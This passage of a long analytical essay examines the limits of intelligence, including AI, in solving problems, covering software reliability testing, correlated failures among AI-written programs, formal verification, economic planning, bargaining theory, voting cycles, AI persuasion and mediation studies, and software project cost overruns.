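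The last row is a real requirement from aviation authorities, who ask that catastrophic failures of a civil airliner's critical systems be rarer than one in a billion hours. This is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

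In the same year, Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If software met a standard of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, testers would wait on average 1.14 million years for the first failure when running one copy, and 114 years when running 10,000.

Repairing faults along the way does not remove the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that when a military command and control system failed for the 40th time, testing had taken 22 times as long as the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, it had taken 70 times as long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli projected the progress of six experimental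 programs toward the aviation standard. They estimated that finding just the last fault that had to be fixed to meet it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how well a program's failure-free operation predicts its future reliability. A tester who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should expect an even chance of another *t* hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, she should put the chance of a million more at about one in a thousand. To be confident of the million hours, she would have to believe the program was reliable before the test began.

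Intelligence can help in forming that prior belief. The 3/λ rule treats the program as a black box, and greater intelligence cannot make an hour of black-box testing reveal more. But a tester can also study the program's design and its maker's record, although the record helps less than one might hope. If a company's last ten programs all met the standard and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance that it will not.

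Faster computers can speed up testing for some programs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day could meet their standard after about 16 months of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so its testing cannot be sped up in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that simulation had since made far more testing possible. Engineers then have to worry about whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the test results is correct. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one important case, though probably not in all.

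Very reliable software is still possible. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches that ran for years with no more than about three minutes of downtime a year. People knew how reliable the switches were because a great many had been in service for a long time.

### Driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same rule to driverless cars in 2016. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher, its makers would need 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate per mile). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not show their cars to be safe by test driving alone before selling them.

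Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now driven almost that far, mostly while carrying passengers. In September 2026 it reported more than 270 million miles with no human driver up to the end of June. Its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 with Waymo's cars and about 1,026 with human drivers. Waymo's cars also had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

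Serious crashes are rarer, but the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers is still far too large to be luck. Through the end of March, over about 220 million miles, Waymo counted 47 fewer serious crashes than expected, a 94 percent reduction. That implies about 50 with human drivers and three with Waymo's cars.

Safety is harder to demonstrate when it is measured by deaths. The target of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so its figures are inconclusive on deaths alone. The cars have also driven only on city roads that the company mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026), so their record provides little evidence about other roads. Strictly speaking, the mile count should restart with each new version of the software, since a repair can introduce a new fault.

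Even so, the general safety case for driverless cars is now strong, and engineers could not have made it in 2016 by reasoning alone. The cars may have driven better than people for years before anyone could be sure. Cities could let them collect the evidence because one bad car endangers only the few people near it. Parnas's missile defence could not be tried in real use on a small scale first, as driverless taxis were in Phoenix.

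Even 270 million miles is far too little to show that aviation's standard has been met. At 25 miles an hour, that distance takes about 11 million hours. Even with no failures in that time, the record could only rule out failure rates above roughly one in 3.6 million hours, which is nearly 300 times the rate allowed for an airliner.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped to get round the testing limit by using several programs at once. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, a computer runs them all, and the majority answer wins. If three programs each fail on a fraction *p* of inputs and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on a fraction

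3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

Testers could feasibly confirm that each program fails once in a million inputs, then calculate that the group fails about three times in a trillion. This calculation assumes that the programs fail independently. If they always failed on the same inputs, the second and third programs would add no reliability.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption in 1984. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, using a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared every answer with a reference program's.

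Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. However, two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, when their individual failure rates implied only about 126 such cases if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Students at different universities made some of the same errors, so having the same teachers does not explain the shared faults.

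Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically correct, but it goes wrong in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. The program written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

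Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs written independently can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are tricky, that every program fails on a tenth of those, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but in this example they fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

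Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The original paper rejected only the hypothesis that the program versions failed independently, and only for one problem. It left open whether voting is worth its cost. The programs were also short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience.

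Two groups have recently repeated the test with AI programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, which can write, run and correct programs by themselves. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 opening tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

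Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed 387 times in the million tests, and a group of three failed 131 times. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, a group would have averaged well below one failure.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. A solution counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem. Voting among five solutions raised the success rate from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44 percent of the improvement that voting would have given if the solutions had failed independently. When all five solutions came from one model, voting gave less than 30 percent of that improvement. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request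 made much less difference than changing the model.

This weakens the optimistic argument that artificial minds, being easy to copy, could make software reliable by checking one another's work. Copies will tend to miss the same mistakes. More capable models should make fewer mistakes, which would improve reliability even if the remaining ones coincide. But engineers still could not replace long tests by multiplying the copies' small failure probabilities together.

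### Proof in place of testing

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those that nobody would think of testing. Programmers write the specification as a mathematical statement and prove that the program always satisfies it, and a second program checks each step of the proof. If this works, reasoning replaces testing for the part of the program that the proof covers, and 3/λ no longer matters there.

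In the 1980s, proving programs correct looked impractical. Brooks thought proofs took too much work to save any labour. Parnas had seen them only for programs of well under 500 lines that did neat mathematical tasks. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed.

By 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia had gone well beyond this with seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. They proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code match a formal specification. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including work on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The proof assumed, among other things, that the hardware behaves as described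 and that a small amount of unproved start-up code is correct.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined how reliable verified software is by studying three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the parts that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified program to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. This is impressive support for proof, since the verified parts were the complicated ones. Testing is still necessary, however, because testing and review found bugs that the proofs had missed.

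Three systems are a small sample. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property of a program turns out to be false.

The greatest obstacle to wider use of formal verification has been the labour it requires, which AI can supply. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues collected more than 12,000 formal specifications, mostly for small programs, and asked language models to write each program and prove that it met its specification. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for this purpose, 44 percent in a system for the popular language Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, which mathematicians also use. AI systems have since proved major open conjectures in mathematics, so writing the proof is unlikely to remain the difficult part for long. Users do not need to trust the AI, because the proof checker rejects any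 invalid step.

The seL4 team spent about nine times as long on the proof as on the kernel. If AI did all the proof work for free, verified software would cost about a tenth as much. Brooks doubted that any single development would bring a tenfold gain, but this one would apply only to software that people want to verify. Someone would also still have to write the specification, which Bursuc and colleagues supplied to their models.

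### Mistakes in the specification

Brooks and Parnas both anticipated this problem. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. More intelligence could prevent such a mistake only if the person writing the specification could have worked out what it should say.

Some mistakes come from poor reasoning. A specification may contradict itself or omit a case that its own definitions allow. A perfect reasoner would find these mistakes by studying the specification alone. The faults in the radar programs suggest that she could also make up for some missing knowledge. Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, the study of how computers handle inexact numbers, but a very able student could have worked out the problem from how the machine rounds numbers.

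Researchers cannot always tell whether a fault comes from the specification or from the programmer. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from the specification. Ron and colleagues gave the AI agents the same specification and traced most of their errors to parts of it that were weak, ambiguous or especially hard. Some shared failures would probably remain even with a perfect specification, since the models that Nogueira and colleagues tested still failed together on precisely specified contest problems.

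Other mistakes happen because nobody writing the specification has the necessary facts. Nobody could have deduced what decoys the Soviet Union would build, or that a hospital's night staff record drug doses differently from the day staff. An intelligent specifier can notice that she does not know something and go to find out. Knight and Leveson's students could e-mail questions about the specification, but they sent only a few. A more intelligent group might have asked more, but they would still have needed someone who knew the answers.

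In 1977, Parnas began rewriting a real-time Navy program using the best academic methods. The project was expected to take two to four years but was still going in 1985. His team could write complete and precise requirements, but making the decisions that went into them was harder, and often they could not decide until they had a system to play with. Requirements came easily only when the team had built something similar before.

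In such cases the programmer cannot discover what the users want, because they have not yet formed a preference. Trying a prototype helps them form one, and may also reveal that they want different things. If nurses want a scheduling program to protect their days off and managers want it to cut overtime, a programmer can prove that the software follows either rule, but the hospital cannot use that proof to decide which rule to choose.

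## Theory of why social problems resist solution

Large social problems, such as a city's lack of clean water, involve thousands of people with different knowledge and aims. Theorists have given four main reasons why even a very intelligent planner might fail to solve them. The planner may lack facts that only other people have, and those people may gain by hiding them. People may also disagree about what would count as a solution, and those who would lose from it may be able to stop it.

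### Knowledge that no planner has

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) conceded that a mind with all the relevant information could work out the best use of a society's resources by logic alone, but he denied that any single mind could have that information. Using resources well depends on facts about a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. These facts change from day to day, and only people nearby know them. A central office cannot get them from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions.

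Those people also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know that the mine closed.

Hayek's argument applies even to highly intelligent planners. A superintelligence that received the same reports as a human planner would lack the same facts, although it might infer more of them.

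The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything in surplus. By the 1960s he thought this was unnecessary, because a computer could solve the equations for these prices in less than a second.

The simplest equations of this kind work out how much of everything an economy has to make. Suppose that consumers want 95 tonnes of steel, that making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and that mining a tonne of coal uses up a tenth of a tonne of steel. If *s* is the total output of steel and *c* the total output of coal, then

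s = 95 + 0.1c and c = 0.5s

The answer is 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal, with five tonnes of the steel used by the mines. For a whole economy, planners write this calculation as *x* = *Ax* + *d*, where *x* lists the total output of each product, *d* lists what consumers want, and *A* records how much of each product goes into making a unit of every other.

Lange was right about computers' speed. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) reports solving a system of 2,600 products in less than a hundredth of a second, though each product needed only one or two others as inputs. Choosing among many ways to make each product is harder, but computers are good at that too.

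The economists Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued in *Information and Economics* (1997) that the facts are also easier to collect than Hayek thought. They pointed out that firms already record their inputs and outputs in spreadsheets, which they could send to a planner. Hayek's shipping agent made his living by knowing which ships had room, but by the 1970s American Airlines had a computer system that tracked empty seats, and travel agents everywhere could soon look them up. Other facts, such as which worker is fastest at which job, could stay in the factory, where the manager would use them to carry out the central plan.

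Cockshott and Cottrell also thought that Hayek overestimated how much information prices carry. When tin becomes more expensive, a manufacturer deciding whether to redesign a product needs to know whether the miners are on strike or the ore is running out, but the price is the same in both cases. In *Hayek and planning* (1996), Cockshott added that a planned economy would need to transmit much less information than a market does.

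These are good objections to Hayek's claim that local facts cannot reach the centre, but the airline example does less to support central planning. The computer recorded which seats were empty but not how much each passenger wanted to travel, and the airline still used prices to find that out.

### Artificial intelligence and central control

Recent AI has revived the argument over local control. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens the case for local control because it can turn practical know-how into data that a head office can copy, and because it lets the head office handle far more of that data at once.

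Their model compares a company that owns all its branches with one whose local managers own them. Suppose that there are *N* branches and that the head office can keep track of *K* of them. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's efforts, and α the share of that value, before any such gain, that the manager could produce without head office. If the branches are alike, central ownership is certain to do better when

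λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

If α = 0.5 and the head office of a chain of 100 cafés can keep track of only ten, coordination has to make the managers' efforts about 15 times as valuable before central ownership is sure to be the better arrangement. If the head office can keep track of all 100, a factor of about 1.5 is enough.

This result holds only if local knowledge can be transferred. If it can't, local ownership is better in the same model, as Hayek would have expected. As an example of central control, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose shops in the 1980s received instructions from a central computer on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. They accept that people may keep an advantage in rare situations, for which there is little data.

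The economist Avi Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that head offices have know-how too. If AI gives a café owner the forecasting skills of a large chain, she may no longer need the chain. Both effects are plausible, and neither paper measures which is larger.

Some economists still think Hayek's objection holds against any AI. In his column *Would AI-enabled communism work?* (Khaleej Times, first published in 2023), Daron Acemoglu took Hayek's remarks on statistics to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with dispersed information. This claim seems too strong, since cameras, phones and tills now record a great deal that nobody wrote down in 1945.

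A direct test of planning against markets would help, but nobody can easily run one. Fernández Salguero simulated one, and the planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the better of two markets (lower is better). He explained why we can learn little about real economies from this result. In a typical simulated world, about 41 percent of industries had no firm, and none could enter. The planner used the full table of what each industry needs from the others, while the firms did not. The simulation also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero.

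### Getting people to tell the truth

Faster computers and better sensors do not give people a reason to report honestly. Joseph Berliner, an American economist who interviewed former Soviet managers, reported in 1957 that managers routinely understated what their factories could make, because a high figure would bring a high target. Even if a computer had solved the planners' equations perfectly, the plan would have been bad because it relied on those figures.

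Cockshott and Cottrell deliberately left incentives out of their reply to Hayek. Fernández Salguero tested what happens when people exaggerate their needs to get a larger share, and found that lying left them worse off on average. But the planner in this test already had a fairly accurate estimate of each person's true need, so it hardly needed the reports, and it penalised anyone whose report was too far from its estimate.

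Power can make the problem worse. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus describes how Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine with a small circle of advisers who could not contradict him. Informants told spies what the spies wanted to hear, and the spies did the same for their superiors, until the false reports reached Putin. Elkus also mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares.

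Greater intelligence would help a planner detect false reports. For example, a factory that reports making 800 tonnes but uses enough electricity for 1,000 may be underreporting its output. The planner would find it harder to check how much a family values a quieter street, or the lowest price at which a farmer would sell his land. Economists have worked out the loss caused by this kind of secrecy in a simple case.

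### A limit on bargaining

Suppose a woman wants to buy a used bicycle. She knows what it is worth to her, and the seller knows the lowest price he would accept. Neither knows the other's figure, so both have a reason to bluff. Sometimes they bluff so much that they fail to agree, even though both would have gained from a sale.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an item, no bargaining procedure can ensure that it is sold whenever it is worth more to the buyer, and only then. The proof assumes that either person can walk away, that nobody else puts in money, and that both care only about their average gain in money. It also assumes that the two valuations are independent and that their possible ranges overlap, with every figure in each range possible.

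The theorem covers every possible bargaining procedure, including haggling, sealed bids and a brilliant mediator. In any bargaining game that both people play as well as they can, a mediator could instead ask each of them for their true figure in confidence and play for them exactly as they would have played. Neither could gain by lying, because the mediator would then play badly on their behalf. Every game therefore has an honest mediation with the same result, so Myerson and Satterthwaite had to check only those mediations.

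Suppose that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. Each writes down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two.

Suppose the seller always writes down his true cost, and the bicycle is worth £60 to the buyer. If she writes £60, her average gain is £9. If she writes £40, she misses some purchases but pays less for the rest, and her average gain is £12. So she offers less than the bicycle is worth to her, and the seller has the same reason to inflate his price.

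When each does the best they can against the other, the seller asks for two thirds of his cost plus £25, and the buyer offers two thirds of her value plus £8.33. They trade only if her value exceeds his cost by at least £25. A buyer with a value of £60 therefore offers £48.33, and a seller with a cost of £40 asks for £51.67. They don't trade, and together they lose a possible gain of £20.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this example. The loss is easy to calculate. Measure money in hundreds of pounds, and let *d* be the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. The probability density of *d* is 1 − *d*, so if every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain would be

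∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6

or £16.67 per meeting. The best workable procedure loses the sales where *d* is less than 1/4, which leaves

∫ from 1/4 to 1 of d(1 − d) dd = 9/64

or £14.06. The ratio is 27/32, about 84 percent. Only 56 percent of the worthwhile sales take place, but the missing ones are those with least to gain.

A mediator could arrange every worthwhile sale if someone else provided a subsidy. To give the buyer and seller a reason to be honest, she would have to give each of them, on average, the entire gain from trade. Together they would receive twice what the trade produces, so the subsidy would have to average £16.67 per meeting.

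A more intelligent mediator cannot beat 84 percent by designing a cleverer procedure, but she might by learning more about the two people. If she could tell from their past dealings that the seller's cost was below £50 and the buyer's value above it, she could set a price of £50 and they would always trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller has only two possible costs, the buyer has only two possible values, and a fixed price works perfectly. The limit therefore depends on how much the mediator knows. But people who expect her to study their past dealings may start disguising those too.

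Competition can also reduce the losses, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a series of proofs that they shrink towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Garratt and Pycia (2014) also showed that two people can sometimes trade efficiently if the value they put on the object depends on how rich they are, a case the original theorem excludes by assumption.

Many social problems, however, involve a few parties who cannot go elsewhere, such as two countries that share a river. Governments sometimes respond by taking away the right to refuse. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had earlier found procedures that are efficient and need no subsidy, as long as some people can be made to take part when they expect to lose. A law that compels them is an institution, and in this case it achieves something that voluntary bargaining could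 not, however clever the parties were.

### Disagreement about aims

People's wishes might conflict even if a planner knew them exactly. Suppose three council members have money for one project and rank the options as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Water | Clinic | Road |
| Ben | Clinic | Road | Water |
| Carla | Road | Water | Clinic |

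Suppose a council of three must choose between a water project, a clinic and a road. Ana and Carla prefer water to the clinic, Ana and Ben prefer the clinic to the road, and Ben and Carla prefer the road to water. Whatever the council builds, two of its three members would have preferred another project, so even a superintelligent adviser could not identify one that the majority wants most. The French mathematician Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

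If each member ranked the projects at random, a cycle would arise in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6 percent. But real opinions are not random. If each member preferred projects whose cost was closer to their own ideal budget, one project would always beat the others. Christian List and colleagues reported in 2013 that people's rankings moved closer to such a pattern after they discussed an issue in organised meetings, especially when they had thought little about it before. So a good adviser could make cycles rarer by helping people understand what they are choosing between.

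She might also find a compromise. If Ana cares a great deal about water and the others care little about their projects, the council could build the water system and promise the others something in return. But finding such a compromise requires knowing how strongly each of the three feels, and they all have a reason to exaggerate.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, gave the best-known account of such conflicts in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called social problems "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" ones such as solving an equation or winning at chess. A wicked problem has no agreed definition, and its solution depends on how it is defined. For example, the solution to poverty is investment if the cause is a lack of local jobs, but training if the cause is a lack of skills. Planners have no clear point at which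 they are finished, and people judge the results as better or worse according to their own values. Planners also cannot experiment without consequences, since a city cannot build a motorway as a trial and then undo all its effects.

If all this is true, more intelligence cannot solve a wicked problem the way it solves a chess problem. But Rittel and Webber listed ten features of wicked problems, and these don't always occur together. In 2013, Robert Farrell and Cliff Hooker argued that many scientific problems also have these features. In 2019, Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe rejected the whole category, arguing that problems differ by degree and that the hardest are those where the people involved are furthest apart politically.

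The critics are right that the label covers too many kinds of problem. A dispute over why people are poor is partly about facts, and a planner with better evidence might settle that part. Building the motorway is an expensive way to learn its effects, and a good traffic model could predict some of them. Intelligence helps much less when people agree on the facts but want different things, though it might still help them find an option that nobody had thought of and most would accept.

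### Known solutions that people block

Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, recalls an engineer at a leading AI company who suggested that AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities. Fukuyama replies that engineers already know how to build a good water system. Many cities lack one because residents do not want to pay more, water workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers do not want the streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some places, armed gangs buy water cheaply, sell it at extortionate prices and use violence against anyone who interferes. A superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, Fukuyama writes, but "it will have no way of overcoming them".

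His argument has three premises: the design already exists, some people would lose if it were built, and those people can stop it. If all three are true, a better design for the pipes will not help. But it does not follow that nothing else a superintelligence did would help.

People have sometimes overcome these obstacles. In 1993 the water authority in Phnom Penh, Cambodia, was losing 72 percent of its water to leaks and theft. By 2008 it was losing about 6 percent and supplying most of the city around the clock, according to a 2010 account by Asit Biswas and Cecilia Tortajada. Its director, Ek Sonn Chan, replaced corrupt staff, installed meters and cut off powerful customers who refused to pay. He was evidently very able, but he also had foreign aid, considerable independence and government support, so it is unclear from this one case how much of the success was due to his ability.

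A superintelligence might also change who loses. If it found a cheap way to lay pipes without digging up the streets, shopkeepers would have no reason to object and bills might not have to rise. In many poor countries, people waited years for a telephone from a state monopoly, until mobile phones let them avoid the monopoly. Mobile phones made the dispute over how to run the telephone company matter less, though they did not settle it.

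The city could also pay the losers. If a new system is worth £100 million to the city and costs the water workers £20 million, the city could give them £30 million and still gain £70 million. Acemoglu explained in 2003 why such bargains often fail. Once the workers give up their jobs, they lose the power to strike, and a later government can stop the payments. An adviser can design a fair agreement, but the workers have little reason to trust it unless courts or some other institution can enforce it.

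### Persuasion and mediation by AI

Part of Fukuyama's claim can now be tested, because AI systems have become very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points on average, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95 percent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). AI was also more persuasive than champion debaters. In a further experiment, it was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity.

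This suggests that a machine could do something about public opposition. A city's residents might well accept higher water bills after talking to such a system. The donations show that AI can persuade people to give money as well as change their survey answers, but a single gift is a much smaller sacrifice than a higher bill every month. The canvassers were also limited to writing, and they may do better in person.

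Some of the opponents in Fukuyama's example have judged their own interests correctly. The gang that sells water will lose its income no matter how persuasive the AI's arguments are, and it can use AI to produce persuasive arguments of its own.

Persuading people also doesn't necessarily solve their problem. An AI could persuade a city to support a water system that leaks or serves only the rich districts. Residents would still lack clean water, even though they agreed on the system.

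Mediation comes closer to a solution, because a mediator has to find something that people on both sides can accept. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a political question. The system drafted several statements that the whole group might endorse, predicted how each member would rank them and chose the most widely acceptable one. After the members criticised it, the system revised it.

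Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, roughly equivalent to four people in 100 changing sides on an evenly divided question. The successful statements also took account of minority objections rather than just repeating the majority's view.

That is a real but modest improvement. The participants agreed on wording, and nobody had to pay a tax or lose a job as a result. They also had little reason to misrepresent their views, unlike negotiators with money at stake.

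People may not want an AI mediator. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch reported in 2025 that Germans in a survey experiment were less willing to take part in a political discussion run by AI than in one run by people, and expected the AI-run discussion to be worse. Those who try it may change their minds, but a mediator can help only people who agree to talk.

Fukuyama's "no way" is therefore too strong. AI can already reduce some of the opposition he describes, and a more capable system could probably reduce more. But nobody has yet shown that AI can overcome opposition from people who understand a plan, expect to lose from it and have the power to block it. A superintelligence that commanded an army or controlled the city's money might overcome that opposition, but it would be using power as well as intelligence.

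### Reform in small steps

Some theorists concluded that reformers should stop looking for complete solutions. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering". A reformer picks a particular evil, such as unemployment, tries a limited remedy and compares the result with what she expected. If the remedy fails, the damage is small and she can try something else. Popper objected to redesigning a whole society at once partly because so many things would change together that nobody could tell which had caused the results. He also thought that rulers who had committed themselves fully to one plan would silence people who reported its failures.

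The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that most officials already worked this way, and defended them in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). They compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, instead of ranking all their aims, listing every possible policy and choosing the best, as theory recommends. Lindblom pointed out that this lets people agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. American liberals supported wider old-age insurance to strengthen the welfare state, while conservatives supported it to reduce unions' demands for private pensions.

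Popper's method deals mainly with missing knowledge, because each step produces feedback. Lindblom's also deals with conflicting aims. Neither does much about a group powerful enough to block even a small step, although such a group has less to lose from a small step than from a large one.

Yehezkel Dror, a political scientist in Israel, objected in 1964 that small changes make sense only if present policies are fairly good and the problem is not changing much. Some remedies also do little until they are large. If each person with a disease infects four others, at least three quarters of the population must be immune before it stops spreading, so a trial that vaccinated 10 percent would miss most of the benefit. Conversely, many programmes that work in small trials disappoint when governments expand them.

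More intelligence should make this kind of reform work better. A more intelligent reformer would choose more informative trials, notice failure sooner and see when a problem needs one large step. But she would still have to wait for some results. If she changed how a city teaches five-year-olds, she would not know for more than a decade whether it helped them get better jobs.

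## Records of thousands of software and construction projects

Researchers have compared the expected and actual costs of thousands of projects, including office software, roads, dams, power stations and the Olympic Games. These records seldom include information on the builders' ability, so evidence about the effect of ability has to come mainly from studies of programmers and other workers.

### The *Chaos Report*

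The most quoted figures come from the Standish Group, an American research firm that surveyed computing executives in 1994. According to its *Chaos Report*, clients would cancel 31.1 percent of software projects before completion, and another 52.7 percent would cost 189 percent of their original estimates. Only about 16 percent counted as successes, meaning they finished on time, on budget and with every planned feature. In 2006 the software engineer Robert Glass complained in *Communications of the ACM* that most papers about a "software crisis" relied on this one report. In *Reducing IT Project Risk*, a set of slides for a Michigan legislative subcommittee, Jaquith (2025) cited the firm for the claim that only 11 percent of government software contracts over $6 million succeed.

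Jørgensen and Moløkken (2006), in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, could not establish what Standish's 189 percent figure meant. Standish sometimes described it as the final cost relative to the estimate and sometimes as the overrun. A project estimated at £1 million would cost £1.89 million on the first reading and £2.89 million on the second. Standish's own breakdown of the survey answers implies an overrun of about 89 percent.

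Even that is far above the 33 or 34 percent that three earlier surveys had found. Standish had asked executives to share "failure stories", which would explain some of the difference. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it had chosen the projects, the firm replied that explaining this would be like giving away its business. One project with a 146 percent overrun had received a fairly kind review because its overrun was below the supposed average of 189 percent.

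Standish later reported much smaller overruns, 69 percent for 1998 and 43 percent for 2002. On the website InfoQ, its founder, Jim Johnson, attributed the drop to changes in software development in the mid-1990s. Jørgensen and Moløkken suspected instead that the later surveys contained fewer failure stories.

Even a perfect survey would face another objection. In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) pointed out that Standish's definition of success depends on the forecast and penalises errors in only one direction. Suppose two teams each spend £1 million. The one that forecast £3 million succeeds, although its forecast was useless, while the one that forecast £990,000 fails. A manager who wants a good score will therefore inflate her forecasts. When Eveleens and Verhoef applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects, the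 results did not match what had happened in those organisations.

Broader complaints about software have continued since the 1994 survey. Robert Charette has covered software failures for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum since 2005. In *Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing* (2025), he reported that annual global spending on information technology (IT) had risen from $1.7 trillion in 2005 to $5.6 trillion, in constant dollars, but that success rates had not markedly improved. IT spending also covers equipment and the running of old systems, so the typical project did not necessarily get three times the money.

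Charette thinks that nearly all failures repeat causes that investigators have documented for decades, such as unrealistic goals and unmanaged risks. If he is right, projects rarely fail for lack of new knowledge. He also expects little from AI tools in the foreseeable future, largely because of organisational politics. But his list of causes includes failures of imagination and an inability to handle a project's complexity, and more intelligent builders might well have less trouble with both.

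### How a few projects dominate the average

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found an average cost overrun of 27 percent in 1,471 IT projects. A minority of the projects accounted for this overrun. One in six ran over budget by 200 percent on average, which adds 33 points to the overall average (200 divided by 6), so the other five sixths must have averaged about 8 percent under budget.

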